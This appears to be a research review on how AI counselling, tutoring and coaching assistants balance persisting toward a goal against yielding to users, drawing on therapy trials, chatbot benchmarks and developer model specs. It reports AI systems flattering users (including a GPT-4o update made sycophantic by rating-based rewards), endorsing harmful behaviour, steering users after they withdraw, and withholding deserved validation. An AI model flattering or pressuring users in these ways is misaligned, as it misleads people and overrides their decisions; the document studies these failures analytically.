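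The result for sustain talk is the most relevant to capitulation. Clients who argued more for the status quo did worse later, but how much they spoke in favour of changing made no difference. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which analyses trials in Goa, India, likewise found that better drinking outcomes depended on less talk against change rather than more talk for it. A reply that agrees with a client's reasons for drinking could therefore do harm if it draws out more of them. These are correlations, though, and clients who are less willing to change may both argue more against it and drink more, whatever the counsellor does.

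Empathy may still matter, even though these studies didn't support the relational route. Their counsellors averaged 4.3 out of 5 for empathy, so there were few with low empathy for comparison. In the trial that led Miller to develop MI, differences in empathy among the nine therapists were associated with large differences in their clients' drinking. Magill and colleagues recommend testing the relational route in ordinary practice, where counsellors probably vary more than in clinical trials. But the pooled result suggests that making an already highly attuned model more attuned may bring little benefit.

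### Trials that changed the counsellor's style

Randomised trials give better evidence of cause. *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) compared a directive, confrontational style of counselling with a client-centred one. Confrontation produced significantly more resistance during the session, and clients who resisted more had poorer outcomes a year later. But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, so the trial shows only that a counsellor's style changes what clients say during the session.

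In the same trial, the more a therapist confronted a client, the more the client drank a year later, with a correlation of 0.65. However, therapists may have confronted the heaviest drinkers most. The comparison of the two styles does not have that problem, and it found no difference.

A later trial removed direction and kept the warmth, which comes close to testing capitulation on real people. Morgenstern and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 139 problem drinkers to full MI, to a version with its relational elements but no direction toward change, or to no therapy. The two therapy groups had four sessions over eight weeks. All three groups cut down their drinking by the same amount. Because people who had no therapy did just as well, the trial had little chance of detecting a benefit from either direction or warmth, so the tie between the two therapies is weak evidence that direction adds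 nothing. The participants were already seeking treatment, and many may have been ready to drink less without a counsellor.

Another trial seems to have found the opposite. *A randomized controlled trial of motivational enhancement therapy* (Sellman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001) compared a structured form of MI with non-directive reflective listening and with no further counselling, in people with mild to moderate alcohol dependence. *B4 findings alcohol matrix*, a review of alcohol treatment research, describes a US study in which adding direction to listening gave no further benefit, and notes that this contradicts a similar 2001 study, apparently the Sellman trial. The review also describes a 2009 study of whether therapists can be too accommodating, conducted mainly with people dependent on alcohol or cocaine. Good working relationships led to better outcomes, but the therapists who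 built the best relationships were not, on average, the most effective.

### Directive therapists and resistant clients

An average over all clients can hide opposite effects in different people. In *Less directiveness by therapists improves drinking outcomes of reactant clients*, Karno and Longabaugh (2005) studied reactance, a person's tendency to resist giving up control to others. Raters watched videotapes of treatment for 141 people with alcohol problems and scored each client's reactance and each therapist's directiveness. The researchers then compared these scores with how much and how often the clients drank in the following year.

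Clients with medium or high reactance drank more if their therapist was more directive, while directiveness made no difference for clients with low reactance. Saitz's *Talking With Patients Resistant to Changing Their Drinking* lists the behaviors that counted as directive: closed questions, interpretation, confrontation, starting new topics, teaching and giving advice. Confrontation, interpretation and starting new topics best predicted heavier drinking among reactant clients.

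Starting topics is an awkward item on that list for anyone who wants a model to be both gentle and persistent. A counsellor who brings a wandering conversation back to drinking is starting a topic, and Chen and colleagues would score that as persistence. If starting topics harms resistant clients even when the counsellor does it gently, some loss of persistence could be good for them. The study doesn't establish that harm, because therapists who introduced many topics may also have confronted clients more, and therapists may become more directive with clients who are doing badly.

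*Patient reactance as a moderator of the effect of therapist structure* (Karno, Longabaugh and Herbeck, 2009) tried to replicate the result by examining how explicitly therapists structured their sessions, and supported only part of it. According to UNIAD's summary, reactance mattered when the therapy followed an intensive course of treatment, and less reactant patients in that group did slightly better with more structure. When the therapy was the patient's only treatment, reactance made no difference, and highly structuring therapists had slightly better results overall.

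The wider literature supports matching the style to the person. *Intake Characteristics as Predictors of Psychotherapy Outcome in a Practice Research Network* cites a meta-analysis of 1,208 patients by Beutler and colleagues, in which highly reactant patients (those who tend to resist direction) did better with less directive therapists, and less reactant patients with more directive ones. A model trained to be equally persistent with everyone would then be too persistent for some users and not persistent enough for others. These two errors could cancel out in an average over all users and look like no effect.

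### A chatbot's sessions with real people

Researchers have much less outcome evidence for language models. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) had 65 university students with mild to moderate distress each complete one chatbot session of cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment in which people learn to identify and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the students had problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations, and exchanged an average of 49 messages with the chatbot in half an hour.

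Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. A score of 40 out of 66 usually counts as competent, and the chatbot reached it in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies.

Whether the chatbot did worse than people depends on which of those studies it is compared with. It scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower against all of them. The difference was under 0.1 and not significant against the six with the best methods, and the chatbot scored half a standard deviation higher against five of medium quality. The overall shortfall must therefore come mainly from the remaining studies, which were presumably the weakest.

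The chatbot outscored human therapists on general skills, such as empathy and collaboration, but was less reliable at identifying a student's key beliefs, guiding the student to new insights and fitting the technique to the person. It got these results with a second model helping it keep to its goal. That model tracked the time and the conversation, and steered the chatbot from building rapport to understanding the problem, applying a technique and closing the session. A session can evidently go through all its stages and still make little progress on the client's problem.

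Herbener and colleagues compared skill and did not measure results, so nobody knows whether students in the 30 competent sessions felt better afterwards than students in the other sessions. The raters knew they were reading a chatbot's words, and they applied a scale meant for audio or video to text. Herbener told Dolan that such assessments may need new methods to deal with sycophancy, since challenging a client's beliefs is often part of helping them change.

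A second study with real people, *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), tested how well an outside judge can tell whether a conversation helped. Fifty people with a personal problem to discuss talked to five models without knowing which was which. They rated each conversation, which gave 183 usable conversations. The researchers then had judge models predict those ratings. The table shows the correlations for Qwen3-235B, the judge they went on to use.

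| What the judge received | Problem resolution | Suitability of replies | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| The conversation and a profile of the user | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Both, and a simulation of the user's thoughts | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The judges in the counselling study read only the conversation, and judges who do this predict rather poorly whether the user felt helped. This matters even more when they judge a concession, because its value depends on how the user interprets it. The participants' own ratings don't measure outcomes either, since a person can leave a conversation satisfied and change nothing.

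### Simulated patients over ten visits

Simulated users let researchers run many long conversations cheaply, but the results are only predictions of how real people would respond. *ChatCLIDS* (Yao, Chafekar and colleagues, 2025) simulates people with type 1 diabetes who hesitate to adopt a closed-loop insulin system, which monitors blood sugar and adjusts the insulin dose automatically. Each patient has reasons for hesitating, such as cost, a bad experience with an earlier pump or fear of losing control. A language model plays a nurse who tries to change the patient's mind using 31 persuasive strategies. Another model, GPT-4o, plays the patient and rates its own willingness to adopt the system from 1 to 10 after every reply.

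For a single visit of up to 24 turns, the score measures how far willingness moved relative to how far it could have moved:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}}}{10 - p_{\text{start}}} & \text{if willingness rose or stayed the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}}}{p_{\text{start}} - 1} & \text{if it fell} \end{cases}$$

A patient whose willingness goes from 4 to 7 gives a score of 0.5, and one whose willingness goes from 4 to 3 gives -0.33. With the plain prompt, all 13 models had a negative average on the most resistant patients, meaning that these patients on average ended the visit less willing than they began. When the nurse had to name and justify a strategy before replying, 11 of the 13 averages were still negative. Evidently, pursuing the goal throughout a visit can set it back, at least with these simulated patients. Yao and colleagues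 did not test a nurse who conceded the point and returned to it later, so their results don't show whether a softer approach would have done better.

In a longer test, each patient had ten visits. After each visit, the nurse model wrote down what had worked and planned the next one. The ten-visit score adds up the patients' average willingness over all the visits. In another version, a second agent, hidden from the nurse model, fed the patient doubts and misinformation between visits. Each cell gives the score for moderately resistant patients, then for highly resistant ones. The single-visit column uses the prompt that requires a named strategy.

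| Nurse model | One visit | Ten visits | Ten visits with outside doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.34 / -0.17 | 57.7 / 35.3 | 37.3 / 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 / 0.03 | 44.1 / 29.2 | 35.8 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 / -0.04 | 38.4 / 22.5 | 33.3 / 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.41 / -0.10 | 21.3 / 11.6 | 33.4 / 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 / -0.08 | 20.7 / 15.0 | 26.9 / 15.6 |

A model's success in one visit did not predict its success over ten. Among the seven models tested on both, o4-mini ranked sixth with these two groups of patients in a single visit, with either prompt, but first over ten visits. GPT-4o did best with moderately resistant patients in one visit but worst with them over ten. If a whole visit is such a poor guide to the outcome of ten, a single reply is probably an even poorer guide. However, the ten-visit tests used only ten patients per group, so the exact ranking of the models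 may not hold.

Clinical experts who read some of the long conversations judged that o4-mini drew more sensible lessons from each visit, while DeepSeek-R1 tended to continue with strategies that weren't working. This may explain o4-mini's success. A model that persists toward a goal may therefore need to give up a particular argument, and a judge who sees only the reply where it does so could think it has lost direction.

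Yao and colleagues write that outside doubts lowered every model's score, but in their own figures GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored higher with the doubts than without. More doubt should not make patients easier to persuade, so either ten patients are too few for a stable result or the score doesn't quite measure what it should. The benchmark also counts every rise in willingness as a success, although accepting the device is the nurse's goal for the patient, who may have good reasons to decline it.

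### Session quality and success with simulated clients

The simulated clients in *MIThinker* are closer to the counselling study. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to write out a counsellor's private reasoning before each reply, including what the client believes, wants and feels, and which MI technique fits. A larger model then writes the reply. They tested this system, MindfulMI, on 190 simulated clients and counted a session as a success if the client came to express motivation to change. A judge model also scored each session from 1 to 5 on the MITI's four scales.

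The table shows counsellors built on GPT-4o. The first has only a description of the task, the second chooses a strategy before replying, and CAMI is a slower system with separate components for tracking the client's state and exploring topics. The second column gives the ratio of reflections to questions.

| Counsellor | Reflections per question | Cultivating change talk | Partnership | Empathy | Success |
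|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 0.28 | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 31.5% |
| Chooses a strategy first | 0.32 | 2.79 | 3.01 | 3.03 | 37.9% |
| MindfulMI | 1.17 | 3.14 | 3.17 | 3.11 | 46.8% |
| CAMI | 0.76 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.10 | 53.1% |

The more successful counsellors scored higher on both a technical scale (cultivating change talk) and a relational one (partnership). This fits the view that technical and relational skills can improve together over a session. Empathy differed much less between the counsellors, so it can't explain much of the gap in success.

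The two most successful systems also reflected far more and asked fewer questions than the others. A counsellor who often only reflects would score lower for goal persistence on Chen and colleagues' single-reply scale. The systems differ in many other ways, so reflection may not have caused their success, but the comparison shows how lower scores for single replies could accompany a better session.

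GPT-4o played the clients, wrote these counsellors' replies and scored the sessions, so the scores may favour its own style. Good sessions by human counsellors averaged between 3.9 and 4.2 on the four scales, while MindfulMI averaged between 3.1 and 3.2, although Yang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. GPT-4o's scores put the best models closer to the middle of the scale than to a good human counsellor.

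### Simulated users who can leave

Unlike these tests, *EmoHarbor* measures how many users give up on the conversation. Its simulated users can say goodbye at any point before the 15-turn limit. For each of 100 user profiles, one model tracks what the user thinks and feels, a second writes what the user says, and a third rates the conversation on ten qualities from the user's point of view.

Ye and colleagues tested 20 models and found that users stayed longer with the higher-rated ones. They attribute most early departures to unhelpful support. This suggests that responsiveness and usefulness both affect $q$, the chance of continuing, since a user may leave a kind conversation that isn't helping. However, they also count "That's all" as a signal to end the conversation, and a user who says it may have got what they wanted.

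The researchers also conclude that models fine-tuned for emotional support do badly, probably because they have learned too narrowly from empathetic conversations. Their results support this for only one of the three they tested.

| Model | Empathy | Problem resolution | Average of ten qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoulChat2.0 (fine-tuned for support) | 1.57 | 1.35 | 1.73 |
| PsyChat (fine-tuned for support) | 2.92 | 2.16 | 2.75 |
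| MindChat (fine-tuned for support) | 3.04 | 2.61 | 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 2.18 | 1.80 | 2.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (general) | 2.63 | 2.12 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-235B (general) | 4.30 | 3.67 | 4.13 |

PsyChat and MindChat, both based on small Qwen models, scored higher on empathy and problem resolution than the general Qwen2.5-7B and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. SoulChat2.0 did badly on both measures, so it is not an example of a model that gained empathy at the expense of problem resolution. Newer and larger general models did better than all three, which suggests that overall ability had more influence than specialised training.

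The real participants in the same study had to stay for at least ten turns, so their conversations can't confirm the departures. A live service could collect this evidence by recording when users leave and asking them why.

### Long conversations and tutoring

A model may also lose its direction simply because the conversation is long. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models keep to an assigned role over more than 100 rounds. It gives the example of a Socratic tutor, which is instructed to ask probing questions instead of giving answers and is useful only if it does so for the whole session.

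Their experiments used eight fictional characters, not tutors. Each model held two kinds of long conversation in character, one of interview questions about the character and one of ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the model the same test questions at each point. This let them measure the effect of length without writing a new conversation for each question.

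As the conversations went on, the models gradually drifted from their assigned roles toward the way they behave without one. The drift was stronger when the model was also carrying out requests. In those conversations, accuracy on a test of precise instructions, such as using at least four different conjunctions, also declined steadily. The models drifted even though the longest conversation fitted easily within the amount of text they can read at once. The conversations were longer than almost any that people have with chatbots, so the drift would probably be smaller in a typical tutoring session.

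The users' messages were fixed in advance, and none of them objected to the role or asked the model to drop it. This kind of drift can therefore happen without pressure from the user or training in warmth. If researchers find that a softened model is less persistent at the thirtieth turn, they should check how much persistence the original model has lost by then, because some of the loss may come from the length of the conversation alone.

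This study did not include students who press for the answer. Suppose a student stuck on an equation writes, "Just tell me, I have to hand this in tonight." A tutor that gives the answer is responsive but probably ends the learning. A tutor that shows the first step and asks for the second also concedes something, but the student still has work to do. If the tutor only repeats its question, it follows the rule, but the student may quit altogether.

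An experimenter could find out which reply works best by randomly assigning students to the three tutors and recording who finishes the session. All the students, including those who gave up, would then try to solve a similar equation without help. Testing only those who finished would favour a tutor that drives weaker students away, and marking the homework would favour the one that gives the answer.

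## When an assistant should persist and when it should yield

A lower persistence score is a problem only if the assistant was right to persist. The student who wants the answer tonight may have a good reason for asking, and a client who thinks their drinking is harmless may be correct.

Suppose a client writes, "I've thought it over and I don't want to work on my drinking any more. Please stop bringing it up." The assistant replies, "That's your decision, and I'll leave it there." On Chen and colleagues' scales, this reply scores 0 for goal persistence and 3 for attunement, so it counts as a capitulation, although the assistant could say little else. Chen and colleagues wrote the scales for clients who argue against changing, and the scores are misleading when a client has decided to stop working on the problem.

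### Objection, distress and withdrawal

A person who objects gives a reason against the goal, or against a step toward it, without cancelling their request for help. A smoker who says that ten a day isn't really a problem is objecting. A person who withdraws cancels the request, as the client above did. Someone who says "I can't face this today" is expressing distress, which is neither an objection nor a withdrawal. The assistant may need to pause, but the remark doesn't show that the person wants anything different in the long run.

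Users' messages are often ambiguous. "I'm done with this" could refer to tonight's session, the method or the whole goal. An assistant can reasonably ask which one the user means, but it should then accept the answer. Asking again after a clear answer puts pressure on the user, even if the wording is gentle.

### The case for yielding

People change their minds, often for good reasons. Someone training for a marathon may find that their knee can't handle the running, or that they would rather spend the time with their children. An assistant that treats every change of mind as resistance can't detect when the goal has become a bad one.

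The goal may also never have been the person's own, since courts, employers and worried partners send people to counselling. An assistant usually gets the goal only from a line someone else wrote in its instructions, and it has little way to check whether the person agreed to it.

An assistant that keeps steering after a refusal is manipulating the person, because it is trying to get around their decision. A soft manner can make this worse, because a series of kind, open questions that all lead back to the same subject is harder to recognise as pressure and reject than a lecture. An assistant also lacks the tiredness and embarrassment that help stop a person from asking repeatedly.

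Users may be less guarded with an assistant than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people talked with an AI instructed to change their minds. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more open to persuasion than those who believed it was a person. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI won't change its own mind, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. Arguing back strengthens people's views by making them produce reasons for them, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade.

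Participants argued more when they were told that the AI could be persuaded, and the AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

These results suggest that a level of persistence acceptable from a human counsellor may be too much from an assistant. They also mean that an assistant can't treat a lack of objections as agreement. But the experiments tested persuasion toward a view the researchers had picked, so they apply most directly to goals set by someone other than the user.

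### The case for persisting

A person who objects often has mixed feelings about a goal they chose and still hold. If the assistant drops the subject, it acts only on the feeling they voiced last and leaves them without the help they asked for.

Some people ask for persistence in advance because they expect to object later. A user might write on Sunday, "I'll try to talk you out of this by Wednesday. Don't let me." An assistant that gives way on Wednesday has ignored a clear instruction. Someone who favors yielding can answer that the user has as much authority on Wednesday as on Sunday. Both sides could accept an agreement that sets limits, such as "If I want to quit, ask me why once, and then do what I say."

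An assistant that agrees with a user's objection out of kindness may strengthen the objection. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports research in which chatbots endorsed users' behaviour in personal conflicts even when it was harmful or illegal. The users became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right.

Repetition is also a poor reason to yield. *FIGS* reports tests in which 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a model that handles one objection well may still give in to the fourth. The assistant should take the fourth objection into account if it contains a new reason. If it only repeats the first, it adds pressure but gives the assistant no new reason to yield.

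How firm an assistant should be also depends on its role. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) advises designers that a companion bot might concentrate on support, a learning bot might firmly nudge someone to stay on track, and a coaching bot should assert authority. It also recommends asking users directly what they are comfortable with. Their answers matter more than the bot's role, because people who choose a coach differ in how hard they want to be pushed.

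### Whose goal it is

The case for persisting depends on who chose the goal. Chen and colleagues consider persistence in MI legitimate "precisely because the client chose the goal", so they don't extend their findings to goals that a system imposes.

Chen and colleagues describe the goal as the change that the client came in to consider. Someone who comes in to consider drinking less has agreed to talk about drinking, but hasn't yet agreed to drink less. The condition therefore allows the assistant to keep the question open, but not to push for a particular answer. The condition may not even hold for everyone in the study's transcripts. The student who thinks their habits are normal for a university may have agreed to talk without wanting to change anything.

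In their textbook *Motivational Interviewing* (2013), Miller and Rollnick treat finding a focus as a separate task that comes before drawing out a client's reasons for change. The goal, or focus, can come from the client, the setting (a stop-smoking clinic exists for one purpose) or the counsellor's expertise, but the client still has to accept it if it comes from the setting or the counsellor. For some decisions, such as whether to donate a kidney, Miller and Rollnick advise the counsellor to stay neutral and explore both sides evenly.

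Miller and Rollnick also warn that the more a counsellor stands to gain from a particular outcome, the less appropriate it is to selectively draw out the client's arguments for it. Applied to software, this would rule out using motivational interviewing techniques to stop customers from cancelling a subscription, because the company profits when they stay.

The table compares three goals. A user has asked an assistant to keep them practising Spanish every evening before an oral exam. A physiotherapist and a patient have agreed on a programme of knee exercises, which an assistant supports between appointments. A gym wants its assistant to keep members from leaving. The messages and replies in the table are invented.

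| Goal and kind of message | The user writes | Reply that favours persisting | Reply that favours yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, distress | "Dad's in hospital. I can't think about verbs." | "I'm so sorry. Leave the verbs tonight. Shall I check in tomorrow about the exam?" | "I'm so sorry. Forget the Spanish. Tell me if you ever want to pick it up again." |
| Spanish, objection | "These drills are pointless. I freeze when I have to speak." | "Then let's practise speaking. Tell me about your weekend, in Spanish, for one minute." | "That makes sense. Do you want to practise differently, or take a break?" |
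| Spanish, withdrawal | "I'm not taking the exam. Stop the reminders." | "I've stopped them. You once asked me to check before you quit, so is this about the exam or a bad week?" | "I've stopped them." |
| Knee, distress | "It really hurts. I'm scared I've torn something." | "Stop the exercises and call your physiotherapist today, so you know whether it's safe to carry on." | "Stop the exercises. That sounds frightening. Do you want help getting someone to look at it?" |
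| Knee, objection | "Three sets a day doesn't fit around my shifts." | "Which set could you manage on a working day? We can ask your physiotherapist about the others." | "Then the plan needs changing. Shall I help you explain that to your physiotherapist?" |
| Knee, withdrawal | "I'm not doing this programme any more." | "That's up to you. Would you like to know what the last four weeks were meant to do?" | "That's up to you. I've turned off the reminders. Do you want your physiotherapist to know?" |
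| Gym, distress | "I've lost my job and I'm cutting everything." | "I'm sorry. You could freeze your membership for free for three months. Would that help, or shall I cancel it?" | "I'm sorry. I can cancel it today without a fee. Shall I?" |
| Gym, objection | "I go twice a month. It's cheaper to pay per visit." | "At two visits, it is. There's also a cheaper off-peak membership. Do you want the details?" | "You're right, it's cheaper. Do you want to switch?" |
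| Gym, withdrawal | "Cancel my membership." | "I can do that. Would you like to hear about a discount first?" | "I've cancelled it. Your last day is the 31st." |

When the goal belongs to the user, the two sides mostly agree on how to respond to distress. Both replies about Spanish drop the task for the evening and differ only on who should raise it again. In the knee example, pain may be a sign of injury, so continuing the exercises would be wrong on either view, since stopping them serves the goal of recovery.

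The replies to objections differ more, but in both the assistant takes the user's reason seriously. In the reply that favours persisting, it keeps the goal and changes the method, while in the other it asks whether the user still has that goal. If the user has said that they freeze when speaking, a minute of conversation practice is probably the better response because it addresses that problem. The patient's objection is different because the assistant didn't set the programme and may not know which exercises are safe to leave out. It can ask what the patient could manage, but the physiotherapist has to approve any changes.

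The gym member's objection is correct, even according to the reply that favours persisting. Information about a cheaper membership might still be useful, but the member didn't come to the gym's assistant for help staying a member, so the assistant can't treat the objection as a sign of mixed feelings to explore.

The two sides differ most over withdrawal. The Spanish learner's earlier request lets the assistant ask one question. The assistant stops the reminders before asking, so the learner can ignore the question and still get what they wanted. The patient's agreement with the physiotherapist gives the assistant less authority than it may appear to, since a patient can leave treatment without anyone's consent. The assistant may offer information once, and the patient may decline it. The assistant shouldn't report the decision to the physiotherapist unless the patient agrees or has already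 agreed to such reports.

In the gym example, the persistent reply is hard to defend because the member has to hear or refuse an offer before the assistant cancels the membership. If the company wants to mention a discount, the assistant could cancel first and then explain how to rejoin at the lower price.

A company's goal often overlaps with the user's. A customer who wants a train ticket and a company that wants to sell one both benefit when the assistant asks for a missing departure time. This overlap justifies persistence only until the customer has what they came for. The booking assistant LUSTER persisted too long when it asked a user for travel details after the user had thanked it and finished.

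### What developers' published rules say

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave, including how they should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy and ability to adapt the tool to their needs as is safe and feasible. Some of the spec's rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users or developers can override. Under the spec, the assistant should also avoid sycophancy, because it exists to help users, not flatter them.

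These principles favor yielding in some cases and persisting in others. A user who tells a tool to stop should expect it to stop. But a user who has asked for a strict tutor has adapted the tool to their needs, and a tutor that gives way at the first complaint is not following their instructions. The principles are less decisive for the gym, since the company and the member both count as people the assistant should empower.

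According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update to the document clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises and what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers. It also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The guidance on premises could affect counselling. For example, the claim that "five beers over an evening isn't binge drinking" is partly factual, and an assistant can correct it without telling the person what to do about their drinking.

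Anthropic deals with conflicts like the gym's more explicitly in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Operators, its term for companies that deploy the model, may restrict or adjust what Claude does, but they may not turn it against the basic interests of the people it is talking to. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid flattery, respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes.

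Long-term wellbeing and the right to decide can conflict when someone gives up a goal that would be good for them. One way to reconcile the two is to treat objection and withdrawal differently. An assistant can be justified in keeping the goal open through objections, out of concern for the person's long-term interests, but it must respect their right to decide and stop when they withdraw.

### What users prefer and what they learn

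Developers often train models on users' ratings, which would work well if people gave the highest ratings to the conversations that helped them most. Hall and Hart (2026) tested something close to this assumption in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* describes the method and results.

The 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the participant's views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

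| | Affirming chatbot | Challenging chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the chatbot, enjoyment and wish to use it again | Higher | Lower |
| How much participants felt they had learned | Lower | Higher |
| Length and depth of participants' own messages | Lower | Higher |

The default chatbot had about the same effect as the affirming one on liking, enjoyment and engagement. In the counselling study, by contrast, untrained models confronted clients far more often than they capitulated. This difference may arise because Chen and colleagues gave their models a counsellor's role and a goal, while a general chatbot discussing someone's relationship has neither. If so, a model that agrees too readily in ordinary conversation might push too hard once it is given a goal.

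The result for learning needs some caution because participants reported how much they felt they had learned, and nobody checked whether they made better decisions. Each participant had one conversation about one kind of problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would come to value a challenging chatbot over months of use.

Hall and Hart interpret the longer and more detailed messages as a sign of deeper thinking, but Tomaino's account suggests that some of the extra writing was self-defence. In counselling, such self-defence would count as sustain talk, which is associated with poorer outcomes. Checking whether the messages show participants reconsidering their position or only defending it would help to decide between the two explanations.

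The experiment also didn't test a chatbot that affirmed the person's feelings while keeping a difficult question open. It compared something like capitulation with something like confrontation, so it can't show whether users would dislike a chatbot that rolls with resistance. They might enjoy that chatbot as much as the affirming one and learn as much from it as they did from the challenging one.

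### What this means for training on ratings

A modest preference for agreement can have a large effect on a model. Suppose users prefer an agreeing reply to a challenging one 60% of the time, and the base model gives the two equally often. Under the exact solution that DPO aims for, training multiplies the ratio of agreeing to challenging replies by

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 2.25, and 69% of these replies would agree with the user. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 58, and 98% would agree. The trained model would then almost never give the challenging reply, even though four in ten users preferred it. The 60% preference for agreement is invented, because each of Hall and Hart's participants used only one chatbot and did not compare replies.

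OpenAI had a version of this problem in 2025. According to Lee, the company updated GPT-4o on 25 April, found that the model had become noticeably sycophantic, and began to reverse the update on 28 April. OpenAI said one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings tended to favour agreement, and the new reward weakened the effect of an existing one that had limited sycophancy.

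Ratings of this kind would reward a counselling or coaching model for giving in. A client who is told that five beers is fine may give a thumbs-up, and the training would not account for the same client's earlier request for help with drinking less. Rating a conversation as pleasant doesn't mean that the client wants to give up that goal, though someone who favours yielding might reply that the rating is also a choice and deserves respect.

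Rewarding disagreement would cause a different problem, because a model that has learned to resist users in general will also resist those who are right, including those with good reasons to abandon a goal. *FIGS* tested eight models with a baseline prompt and with one instructing them to put accuracy first. The accuracy prompt made every model less sycophantic, but the models also failed more often in the 110 scenarios where the user deserved validation. About half of these new failures fell into the two most severe grades. Even without the accuracy prompt, Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy and the highest rate of withheld validation, at 26.4%.

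Ratings would be better if they covered the user's goal as well as the conversation. A service could ask users at the start what they want and how firmly the assistant should hold them to it, then ask a month later whether it helped and whether it pushed too hard. It would need to ask people who had left too, since they are the most likely to have found the assistant too pushy or useless. A developer could base the model's reward on these later answers as well as the immediate ratings, and separately penalize it for continuing after a user clearly withdraws.

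Lee suggests letting users set the level of challenge, with less agreement as the default in counselling and in conversations about major decisions. Users' long-term aims would then influence the assistant more than their reaction to a single reply, but only if people were willing to choose a less agreeable assistant. Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to the challenging chatbot, though they hadn't asked for a difficult conversation. An experiment could let people choose the setting beforehand, tell them they can change it at any time, and record how many keep it after the first uncomfortable reply.
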